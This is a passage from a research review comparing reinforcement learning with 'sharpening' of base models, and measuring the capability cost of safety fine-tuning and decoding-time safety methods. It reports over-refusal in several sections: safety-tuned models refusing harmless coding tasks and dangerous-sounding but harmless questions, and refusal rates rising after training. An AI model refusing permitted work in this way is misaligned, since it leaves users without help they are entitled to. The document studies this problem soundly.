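| Trained model | Solved by both | Solved only after training | Solved only before training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
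| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem about once in 8,000 attempts can succeed in one set of 8,192 attempts and fail in another. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it could explain the Phi-4 figures but not plausibly the split of 48 against 175. A short training run doesn't explain that split either, because ProRL's developers trained it for an unusually long time.

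These losses came with large improvements in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt and its base model solved 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. On three puzzle tasks, however, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

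Several of the base models in this comparison were already good at reasoning. ProRL started from a small model trained to imitate a much stronger one, which left fewer new problems for it to learn to solve through reinforcement learning. The OLMo model had more room to improve and gained proportionally more, although it still lost more than it gained.

The most direct evidence for sharpening comes from problems that a model appears to learn to solve through training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but solved after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved an average of 23.5% of the problems in a single attempt, 78% within eight attempts, and all 29 within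 64.

These problems were easy to solve by selection, since a reliable checker choosing among eight samples would have solved most of them. The set of problems is also small. Even with no exceptions among 29, the base model could still fail to solve up to about one in ten such problems in 64 attempts.

Some of the gain from training may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Du and colleagues scored another small model in two ways, once requiring the answer in a set format and once accepting it in any form. A short training run raised the first score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the second only from 27.5% to 30.8%. On one problem about DVDs, the base model worked out the correct answer, 7, but lost the mark because it left out the answer tags. A further 2,000 training steps improved the reasoning somewhat, raising the format-free score from 30.0% to 40.8%.

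Worked examples in the prompt also raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. The base model therefore seems to have already had most of the skill needed for the easier problems, but the evidence is much weaker for the harder ones.

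### Starting reinforcement learning early

Reinforcement learning may have little left to add to a fully pretrained model. To test this, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@8 and pass@32 also rose substantially.

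When the researchers first trained the model to imitate correct solutions, pass@32 rose considerably, then fell slightly during the reinforcement learning that followed. They suggest that imitation had already shown the model how to solve those problems, so reinforcement learning could only refine what it had learned. Without the imitation stage, the model had to find solutions for itself.

Format is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the base model had eight worked examples in its prompt and the trained model had none. But some runs on the earliest copies did not improve at all, and the gains were weaker on harder problems. Training on about 23 correct solutions per problem also gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning did.

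Bansal and colleagues call a rise in pass@k at large $k$ an expansion of the model's distribution, but pass@32 doesn't show whether a solution is new or was previously just rare. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, pass@32 rises from 3% to 97%, although a few thousand attempts would probably have solved the problem before training. For an operator who can draw only 32 samples, that is a new ability in practice, but it is still consistent with reinforcement learning that only reweights existing responses.

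### Power sampling

"Sharpening" has two meanings in this debate, and they lead to different predictions. It can mean increasing the frequency of correct answers that the base model can already give, which requires a way to identify them. It can also mean making the base model's most probable responses even more probable, whether or not they are correct, which an output-level method can do using only the base model's own probabilities.

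Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

Lowering the temperature applies the same operation to one token at a time, which gives a different result. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. The second has a probability of 60% and leads to three equally likely continuations, so each of those complete responses has a probability of 20%. With $\alpha=2$, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$ and chooses the second 69% of the time. Power sampling weights each opening by the complete responses it leads to, which gives $0.4^2$ and $3\times0.2^2$, and chooses the first 57% of the time.

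The program can't compute the sum over all possible responses, so it uses an approximation. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites the text from there. It keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is, correcting for how likely it was to propose each. It repeats this rewriting step ten times per block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

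With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. On programming problems, it scored 57.3%, against 53.7% for the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Unlike reinforcement learning, it did not reduce the share of problems solved over many attempts. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain. It was up to 12.6 times faster and scored 75.8% on MATH-500.

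This result is impressive for a method that uses no training and no checker. However, lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%, which is about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. Any operator who controls sampling could therefore get much of the apparent benefit of training by changing that setting.

### Comparing sharpening with a reward for correct answers

The success of power sampling suggests that a reward for correct answers may be unnecessary. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by training two versions of a model with the same procedure. They rewarded one for correct answers and the other for responses to which the base model assigned high probability. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of competition problems.

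| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Power sampling ($\alpha=4$) | 27.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Trained on probability, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 28.5% | 13.6% |
| Trained on probability, end of training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Trained on correctness, end of training | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

On these problems, power sampling did slightly worse than ordinary sampling. Training on probability helped at first and then ruined the model. The methods' scores were much closer on easier problems. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 58.3% to 65.8% with power sampling and to 66.9% after training with a reward for correctness. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses, scored highest, at 69.2%.

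The collapse occurs because every extra token lowers a response's probability or leaves it unchanged, so a model rewarded for probable responses learns to write short ones, even when a problem needs a long solution. When the researchers calculated the reward over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early no longer helped, the three-billion-parameter model finished training at 60.0% on MATH-500, compared with 19.6% with variable-length responses.

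Mittal and colleagues conclude that training on task rewards does more than sharpen. They are right if sharpening means making a model's probable responses more probable, because a reward for correctness can make a rare correct answer common. But the base model may still have been able to produce that answer all along. Their conclusion therefore does not contradict Yue and colleagues, whose evidence concerns sharpening in the other sense, making answers the base model could already produce more likely.

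### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared these explanations in one setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their main test was the 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then made a series of changes to how the base model generated text and measured how much of that gain each change recovered.

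Power sampling recovered almost none of it. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for always taking the most probable token. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, about the same as always taking the most probable token. A variant that rewrote text only from selected positions reached 9.8% on all 120 problems. The share of responses that ended without an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses became repetitive. Power sampling did improve scores on the easier MATH-500, by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points across three base models. This gain was smaller than Karan and Du's, partly because the ordinary sampling in this comparison already used a low temperature.

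The second change was to use the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, given the same text so far. Everywhere else, the program sampled from the base model as usual. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain in three pairs of models, including one pair from the Llama family.

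An earlier token-replacement experiment, in *Sparse but Critical*, had found similar results. Zhang and colleagues then tested which of the tokens taken from the trained model mattered. Every response from the mixed decoder began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", without replacing any other tokens, raised accuracy to 13.2%, which was 35% of the mixed decoder's gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points.

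Those later tokens were hard to imitate. In a sample of successful responses, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only a small share were words such as "Wait". The placement of "Wait" matters. The trained model uses the word often, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

Most of the benefit of the later replacements came from the trained model's choice of token rather than from avoiding random sampling in those places. The researchers kept the "Alright" opening and the same rule for where to intervene, but inserted the base model's own most probable token. Accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when the trained model supplied the tokens. According to Zhang and colleagues, the base model's confidence is already a good guide to where training changes its probabilities most, and the difficulty lies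 in choosing what to write there.

### How the results separate rarity from information

A larger run with hundreds of samples per problem shows how far repeated attempts could replace training.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Mixed decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
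| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Reading (b) of the claim concerns behaviour that is too rare to find with a practical number of attempts. Rarity was not much of an obstacle to matching the average gain on this test. With a perfect checker to pick the right answer, the base model solved as many problems in four attempts as the trained model did in one. Rarity was a greater obstacle on the harder problems, where the base model needed between 16 and 64 attempts to match 16 by the trained model. Even after 256 attempts, the base model had not solved more than a third of the problems. A gain in pass@32 cannot settle the debate, because the trained model was still about 8.5 points ahead at 64 attempts but had lost its lead by 256.

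Reading (c) is that an output-level method adds no information of its own. Power sampling closely fits this description because it uses only the base model's probabilities and a few fixed settings, and on AIME it did not reproduce the effect of training. The mixed decoder also left the base model's weights unchanged, but it reproduced nearly all of that effect. Its responses averaged 6,217 tokens, including about 250 borrowed tokens, each chosen by a model that had read the problem and everything written so far. The word "Alright" falls between these two methods. It is the same for every problem and conveys almost nothing about the solution, so the third of the gain it recovered is good evidence of ability the base model already had.

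The base model could often produce a correct answer within a few attempts, but sharpening its own preferences did not make correct answers more common, so (b) and (c) are separate claims. Making them more common required an outside signal, which a checker can supply after the response is complete or a trained model can supply during it. The only method that failed was the one without this signal. Changing the base model's weights was one way to use it.

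This shows that the trained model's accuracy does not require its narrower range, though the method still depends on training because it borrows tokens from a trained model. With 256 attempts, the mixed decoder solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, a difference with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Choosing at random between whole responses from the base and trained models, in proportions that gave the same single-attempt accuracy, solved only 61.5%. The mixed decoder's 5.9-point lead over the base model was not statistically significant. The mixed decoder also runs two models for every token, so it uses more compute for the same number of attempts.

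Zhang and colleagues say these results do not prove that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could not reach. No finite number of samples could prove this, because repeated failure does not show that success is impossible. The experiments support a claim about how many attempts a model needs to find a solution, and the "boundary" of its ability depends on how many attempts a researcher can run.

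### From mathematics to safety

All of these studies used models that are small by current standards. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and most of the studies used far smaller ones. The tests of "Alright" and "Wait" used only one model, with four billion parameters. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models, which might build new skills out of earlier ones when trained for longer on more varied tasks.

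A more serious problem for safety is that no program can reliably tell whether a reply to someone asking about an overdose was careful enough, whereas a program can recognise the one correct answer to a mathematics problem. Pass@k depends on someone being able to identify the good response among $k$, so for safety it describes what selection could do with a perfect judge and overstates what it will do with a real reward model. The base model's 61.6% at 256 attempts would be of little use to an operator who could not tell which of the 256 answers was right.

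The closest evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests, such as asking for film recommendations, with replies judged by another language model. Karan and Du found that power sampling beat ordinary sampling on all three of their models, and also beat versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one model, sampling at a lower temperature did better than power sampling. This shows that sharpening can improve answers that can't be checked automatically. But the test measures general helpfulness, not safety, and the reinforcement learning models were trained on a different task.

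There is reason to doubt that power sampling would make a model safer. It helps in mathematics when a model's most probable answers tend to be correct, but the most probable response to a harmful request may be to comply. If a model had only two possible responses, compliance at 84% and refusal at 16%, power sampling with $\alpha=4$ would reduce the chance of refusal to about 0.1%. A real model can word each response in many ways, so the result would depend on how its probability is spread among those wordings. The bias towards short responses would also favour a curt reply of either kind over a careful explanation.

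The mixed decoder seems more likely to carry over to safety, because guidance models already steer base models towards refusals in the same way. In mathematics, though, the trained model had learned from a reward that was almost always right. A safety-trained model has usually learned from a less reliable signal, and using its tokens also brings its mistakes into the output.

Losing the ability to produce some solutions is a drawback in mathematics, but losing the ability to produce harmful answers is often the purpose of safety training. Someone trying to misuse a model can ask repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, so the relevant figure is the attacker's pass@k. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. If training lowers the rate to 0.001%, that chance falls to 0.1%. Such a reduction would make the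 model far safer even if training only sharpened its existing tendency to refuse.

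## What safety fine-tuning costs in capability

Safety fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, translation or following detailed instructions. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, or the alignment tax. Much of the appeal of output-level methods depends on this loss, because leaving the weights unchanged is only an advantage if changing them harms the model.

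### Measuring the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks:

$$\mathcal{T}=\max\{0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\}$$

Here $J$ is the average score, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after safety training. A model whose score falls from 65 to 60 has a tax of five points, and one whose score rises has no tax. This definition leaves open whether safety training lowers the score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes what the experiments are meant to test.

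A model may score lower after safety fine-tuning because it lost an ability or because it refuses to use one it still has. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, observed such refusals on coding tests. The standard testing software began every response with a line announcing a Python script, which led models to start writing code immediately. Without that line, a model that had undergone full-parameter safety fine-tuning often refused harmless coding tasks. Part of the measured drop in capability can therefore be over-refusal rather than lost ability.

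### Why safety training affects other abilities

A model uses the same weights for refusing requests and for doing arithmetic. Training adjusts them using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the training loss (a measure of error) would rise if each weight increased. A safety update moves the weights a small step of size $\eta$ against the safety gradient $g_s$. If $g_r$ is the gradient for some other task, that step changes the other task's loss by approximately

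$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The safety step also helps with the other task when the sum is positive, but harms it when the sum is negative, because the two tasks then pull the weights in opposing directions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, consider this interference one important source of the tax. They also mention the choice of training data, badly calibrated refusals and the settings of the training program.

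### Early findings

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that a prompt containing 14 model conversations lowered small models' scores but barely affected large ones. They warned that more intensive methods might reduce capability more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on human preferences, and its score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, fell from 27.5 to 13.1. Mixing pretraining text into the training raised it only to 15.2. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that a three-billion-parameter model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension as its reward rose. Of the remedies they compared, averaging the weights from before and after training gave the best compromise between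 reward and capability.

### The tax on reasoning models

The losses can be much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. They compared two kinds of example. DirectRefusal examples follow each harmful question with the same one-line thought and a refusal. SafeChain examples include a long chain of reasoning, written by another model, before the answer.

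The researchers measured accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems, MATH-500, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To measure safety, they used an automated judge to count harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
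| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but roughly halved average accuracy, and the model scored lower on all three tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the chat model. SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME 2024 amounts to just three of 30 problems, so the drop on MATH-500 is better evidence of a real loss.

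Huang, Hu and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models made from the same chat model. After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost eight points and became no safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost only one point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A DeepSeek model had also written the SafeChain reasoning, so the researchers suggested that training on familiar text does less damage.

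The experiment probably overstates how much capability a careful developer would lose. The DirectRefusal model was trained for five passes on 5,000 examples of the same short thought followed by a refusal, with no examples that required solving a problem. It may have learned to stop thinking early, or to refuse in general. Huang, Hu and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how developers make such models, and they quote DeepSeek's report, which describes a final training stage that targets both harmlessness and reasoning.

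### Restricting the update with low-rank adapters

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal examples but limited how the weights could change. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A rank-one adapter can respond to only one pattern in the layer's input and push the output in only one direction. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

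Full fine-tuning changed a 14-billion-parameter model much more broadly than refusal might require. A few directions in a model's activations largely control refusal, but the fine-tuning changes had an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best adapters matched or slightly beat the original model on AIME and two coding tests, and did slightly worse on GPQA. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, they scored about 0.03 below full fine-tuning. On the 14-billion-parameter model, they were about as safe as full fine-tuning, with a small but persistent loss of accuracy. These comparisons slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers saved a version after each of ten passes through the data and could pick the best one afterwards.

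They explain the result with a simplified linear model of training. In this model, the safety data contain slight noise in the inputs that the old task relies on, so full fine-tuning gets the lowest loss by setting the old task's weights to zero. An adapter with just enough capacity for the new task has none left over to erase the old one. If its rank exceeds what the new task needs by $\Delta$, the error on the old task is at most about

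$$\frac{\Delta}{D}$$

of the error the model would make by always outputting zero, where $D$ is roughly the number of directions the old task uses. With a surplus rank of three, that is 3% for an ability spread over 100 directions and 30% for one spread over ten.

Adapters do not always preserve capability. The theory predicts that they protect complex abilities such as reasoning better than simpler ones. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained a small chat model for safety and tested it on simpler language tasks, the adapter no longer gave a good balance between safety and capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also found that adapters preserved two chat models' ability to follow instructions less well than full fine-tuning did.

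### Removing the harmful part of the update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is gradient projection. They take a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers and calculate the gradient for each of these two abilities. From every safety gradient, they then subtract the part that lies along those directions:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\sum_j \langle g_s,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

where the $u_j$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the two ability gradients. Suppose a model had only two weights, and a safety step would raise the first by 3 and the second by 4. If the loss on general tasks currently depends only on the second weight, projection cancels the change of 4 and keeps the change of 3. The model still becomes safer, but more slowly.

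They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on 10,000 safety examples. The table gives the model's scores before this safety training and after each of three versions of it. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter | Full fine-tuning with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety on harmful requests) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 87.4 |
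| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 | 63.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 69.7 |

Even full fine-tuning did not lower GPQA scores and lowered MMLU scores only a little, so the near-collapse of s1.1-32B is not typical of safety training. Projection recovered most of the loss in instruction following but slightly reduced safety. It barely improved AdvGLUE scores. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it recovered only about a third of the ten points lost on IFEval.

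The method protects only the abilities that the reference examples represent. In a version trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the SimpleQA score was 1.9% with helpfulness examples alone and 3.4% when truthfulness examples were added. The directions also go out of date as the weights change. Calculating them only once left the SimpleQA score at 1.5%, about the same as with no protection. Recalculating them increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

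### Rewriting the safety examples

The third remedy builds on the suggestion that training on familiar text does less damage. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the model rewrite each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words, then train it on the rewrites. If a rewrite rambles or comments on the instructions, they use the original text instead. A model already gives fairly high probability to text in its own style, so learning to produce it should require smaller changes to the weights.

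Training s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal examples cut its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples, it fell only to 48.7%. The average share of safe responses on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the originals and to 96.3% with the rewrites. On the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the originals and to 60.1% with the rewrites. Both models therefore still lost eight or nine points of accuracy with the rewrites. The larger model was also easier to trick when trained on the rewrites than on the originals, responding safely to 82.0% of one set of disguised harmful requests instead of 91.6%.

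Familiar style may not fully explain why rewriting DirectRefusal helps, because rewriting also replaces one fixed sentence with a thousand different ones, and that variety could help by itself. On STAR-1, a safety dataset whose examples already contained careful reasoning, rewriting added only 3.4 points of accuracy. Training a model on its own text can still reduce its capability. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, a model trained on its own highest-scoring responses got worse at translation.

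Training a low-rank adapter on the rewritten examples gave the best result. Accuracy rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%, and safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. The same kind of adapter trained on the original examples also preserved accuracy, at 58.0%, but safety stayed at 38.3%. An adapter can preserve accuracy simply by failing to learn the safer behavior, so accuracy figures are hard to interpret without the matching safety figures.

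Xie and colleagues also found that training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal raised safety from 38.3% to 89.3%, which supports the idea that the model could already refuse and training only had to bring this out. But the model then refused about half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, none of which it had refused before. Training on a thousand examples gave almost the same refusal rate on these questions. Another dataset, R1-ACT, includes harmless requests for the model to answer, and after training on all of it, the model refused only about a fifth of the dangerous-sounding questions.

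### Whether the loss is inherent

Large losses in capability seem to come from particular training recipes, not from changing the weights in itself. Starting from the same model and the same set of refusals, Xie and colleagues got reasoning accuracy of 18.5% with one recipe and 59.2% with another, and the model was about equally safe in both cases. Other recipes have also kept the loss small. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) test small random changes to the weights, move towards those that score well, and keep pulling the weights back towards their starting values. With 30 training prompts, this made a three-billion-parameter reasoning model safer and largely preserved its accuracy in mathematics. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding safety text during pretraining also has only a "marginal effect" on general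 capabilities.

It is less clear whether safety fine-tuning can avoid capability loss on every task. To protect capability, SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning, trains on safety and reasoning problems together, and removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning. On a seven-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the general average fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. But one test in that general average, the coding test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The method's mathematical guarantee also allows small losses to build up over many steps. These studies don't prove that some loss is unavoidable, but none of the remedies has eliminated it across a broad range of tasks.

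Over-refusal has been harder to avoid. The original seven-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests, averaged over three test sets. After SAVeR² training it refused 22.3%, even though the training included harmless requests for it to answer. When trained without those requests, it refused 47.7%.

The evidence is thinnest for the largest models and for long tasks. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but the recent fine-tuning experiments used models with 32 billion or fewer, apart from one on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Sun, Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%, but MMLU tests general knowledge and is a poor measure of how well a model reasons through a hard problem. The capability tests are also mostly separate questions with short answers or small programs. None of the results covers agentic work, in which a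 model takes many actions in a row to finish a task. Small losses could matter more there. If a model had a 1% chance of refusing needlessly at each of 50 steps, it would interrupt about 40% of its tasks.

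## What output-level methods cost in capability

Output-level methods do not change the model's weights, but they can still reduce the capability users receive. The change in ordinary task scores while a method is running is the figure to compare with the safety tax of fine-tuning. Researchers have measured this change for several decoding-time and selection methods, and the results range from a gain to a loss of half the model's mathematics score.

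### Proxy-tuning on a pretrained model

The most favourable result comes from early 2024, when Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Proxy-tuning adds the effect of a small model's fine-tuning to a larger model's logits, and the small model here was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They compared the proxy-tuned model with the 70-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta had fine-tuned directly.

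| Test | Pretrained | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (truthful and informative) | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues calculate that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained and directly tuned models, averaged over the five tests. On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Its answers were informative almost as often (92.8% against 93.8%), so it didn't become more truthful by avoiding the questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that decoding-time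 methods may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

Proxy-tuning closed only 53% of the gap in mathematics, well below its average. It also did worse than direct tuning on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the evidence that it preserves knowledge better is mixed. When Liu and colleagues used guides trained for a single task, the combined model almost matched direct tuning on trivia questions (62.7% against 63.1%) but fell well short in mathematics (53.9% against 67.9%) and on programming problems (70.7% against 89.2%). This kind of guidance seems to preserve factual recall better than the ability to do tasks with many dependent steps.

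These figures measure the extra capability that direct tuning would have delivered. None of them is a loss relative to the pretrained model, which did poorly on all five tests because it had never learned to answer questions. A chat model has more capability to lose, because it can already do the tasks before anyone applies a safety method.

### Truthfulness methods on a chat model

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested whether gains like these carry over to a chat model. Its main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already gave truthful and informative answers to about 61% of TruthfulQA questions when it always chose its most probable token. On a sample of 100 questions, it scored 59% this way and 61% when it sampled at a temperature of 0.3. No method that intervened on tokens or activations beat that setting.

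On the 100 questions, contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's logits from the main model's, scored 57%, and a small trained adapter that corrects the logits scored 60%. On all 817 questions, that adapter scored 59.1%, two points below the unmodified model. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter scored lowest on the 100 questions, at 49%, so changing the weights did not preserve the score here any better than changing the outputs.

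The results for contrastive decoding show why a safety evaluation should also measure capability. As Sun increased the strength of the method, the model became more cautious but no better informed. The share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, while the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42% and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%.

These differences are mostly small enough to be noise. Sun calculates that the full test could reliably detect only effects of about 4.8 points or more, so Sun can rule out large gains but not modest ones. On a second chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the logit adapter scored 3.9 points above the untouched model on TruthfulQA, but slightly below it on two other tests of factual accuracy. Sun did not test proxy-tuning. The results probably differ from Liu and colleagues' because their pretrained model had not yet had the training that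 makes chat models more truthful, so a guide could add much more.

Letting the model reason at greater length worked better. Prompting Llama to think step by step raised its score from 61% to 73% on a sample of 200 questions. Asking it to criticise and revise its finished answer, a form of output-level rewriting, raised its score on all 817 questions from 61.1% to 64.1%. That was the only statistically significant gain among the methods Sun ran on the full set.

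### SafeDecoding on mathematics and code

Safety methods can do more damage than truthfulness methods, because they push the model towards refusing. SafeDecoding is the most thoroughly measured example. It uses a safety expert, which is a copy of the base model that someone has fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. If $p_b$ is the base model's probability for a token and $p_e$ the expert's, the method uses

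$$\tilde p = p_b+\alpha\,(p_e-p_b)$$

The output comes from the base model alone when $\alpha=0$ and from the expert alone when $\alpha=1$. The method leaves the base model's weights fixed but needs a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may be why researchers disagree about whether to call the method fine-tuning.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. They compared it with Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding and their own method, NGSD, both of which use a much smaller safety-trained guide.

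| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | NGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 21.5% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.5% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

SafeDecoding lowered each model's score by more than ten points and cut Vicuna's by about half. Grade-school problems don't call for any safety intervention, so the whole loss is a side effect.

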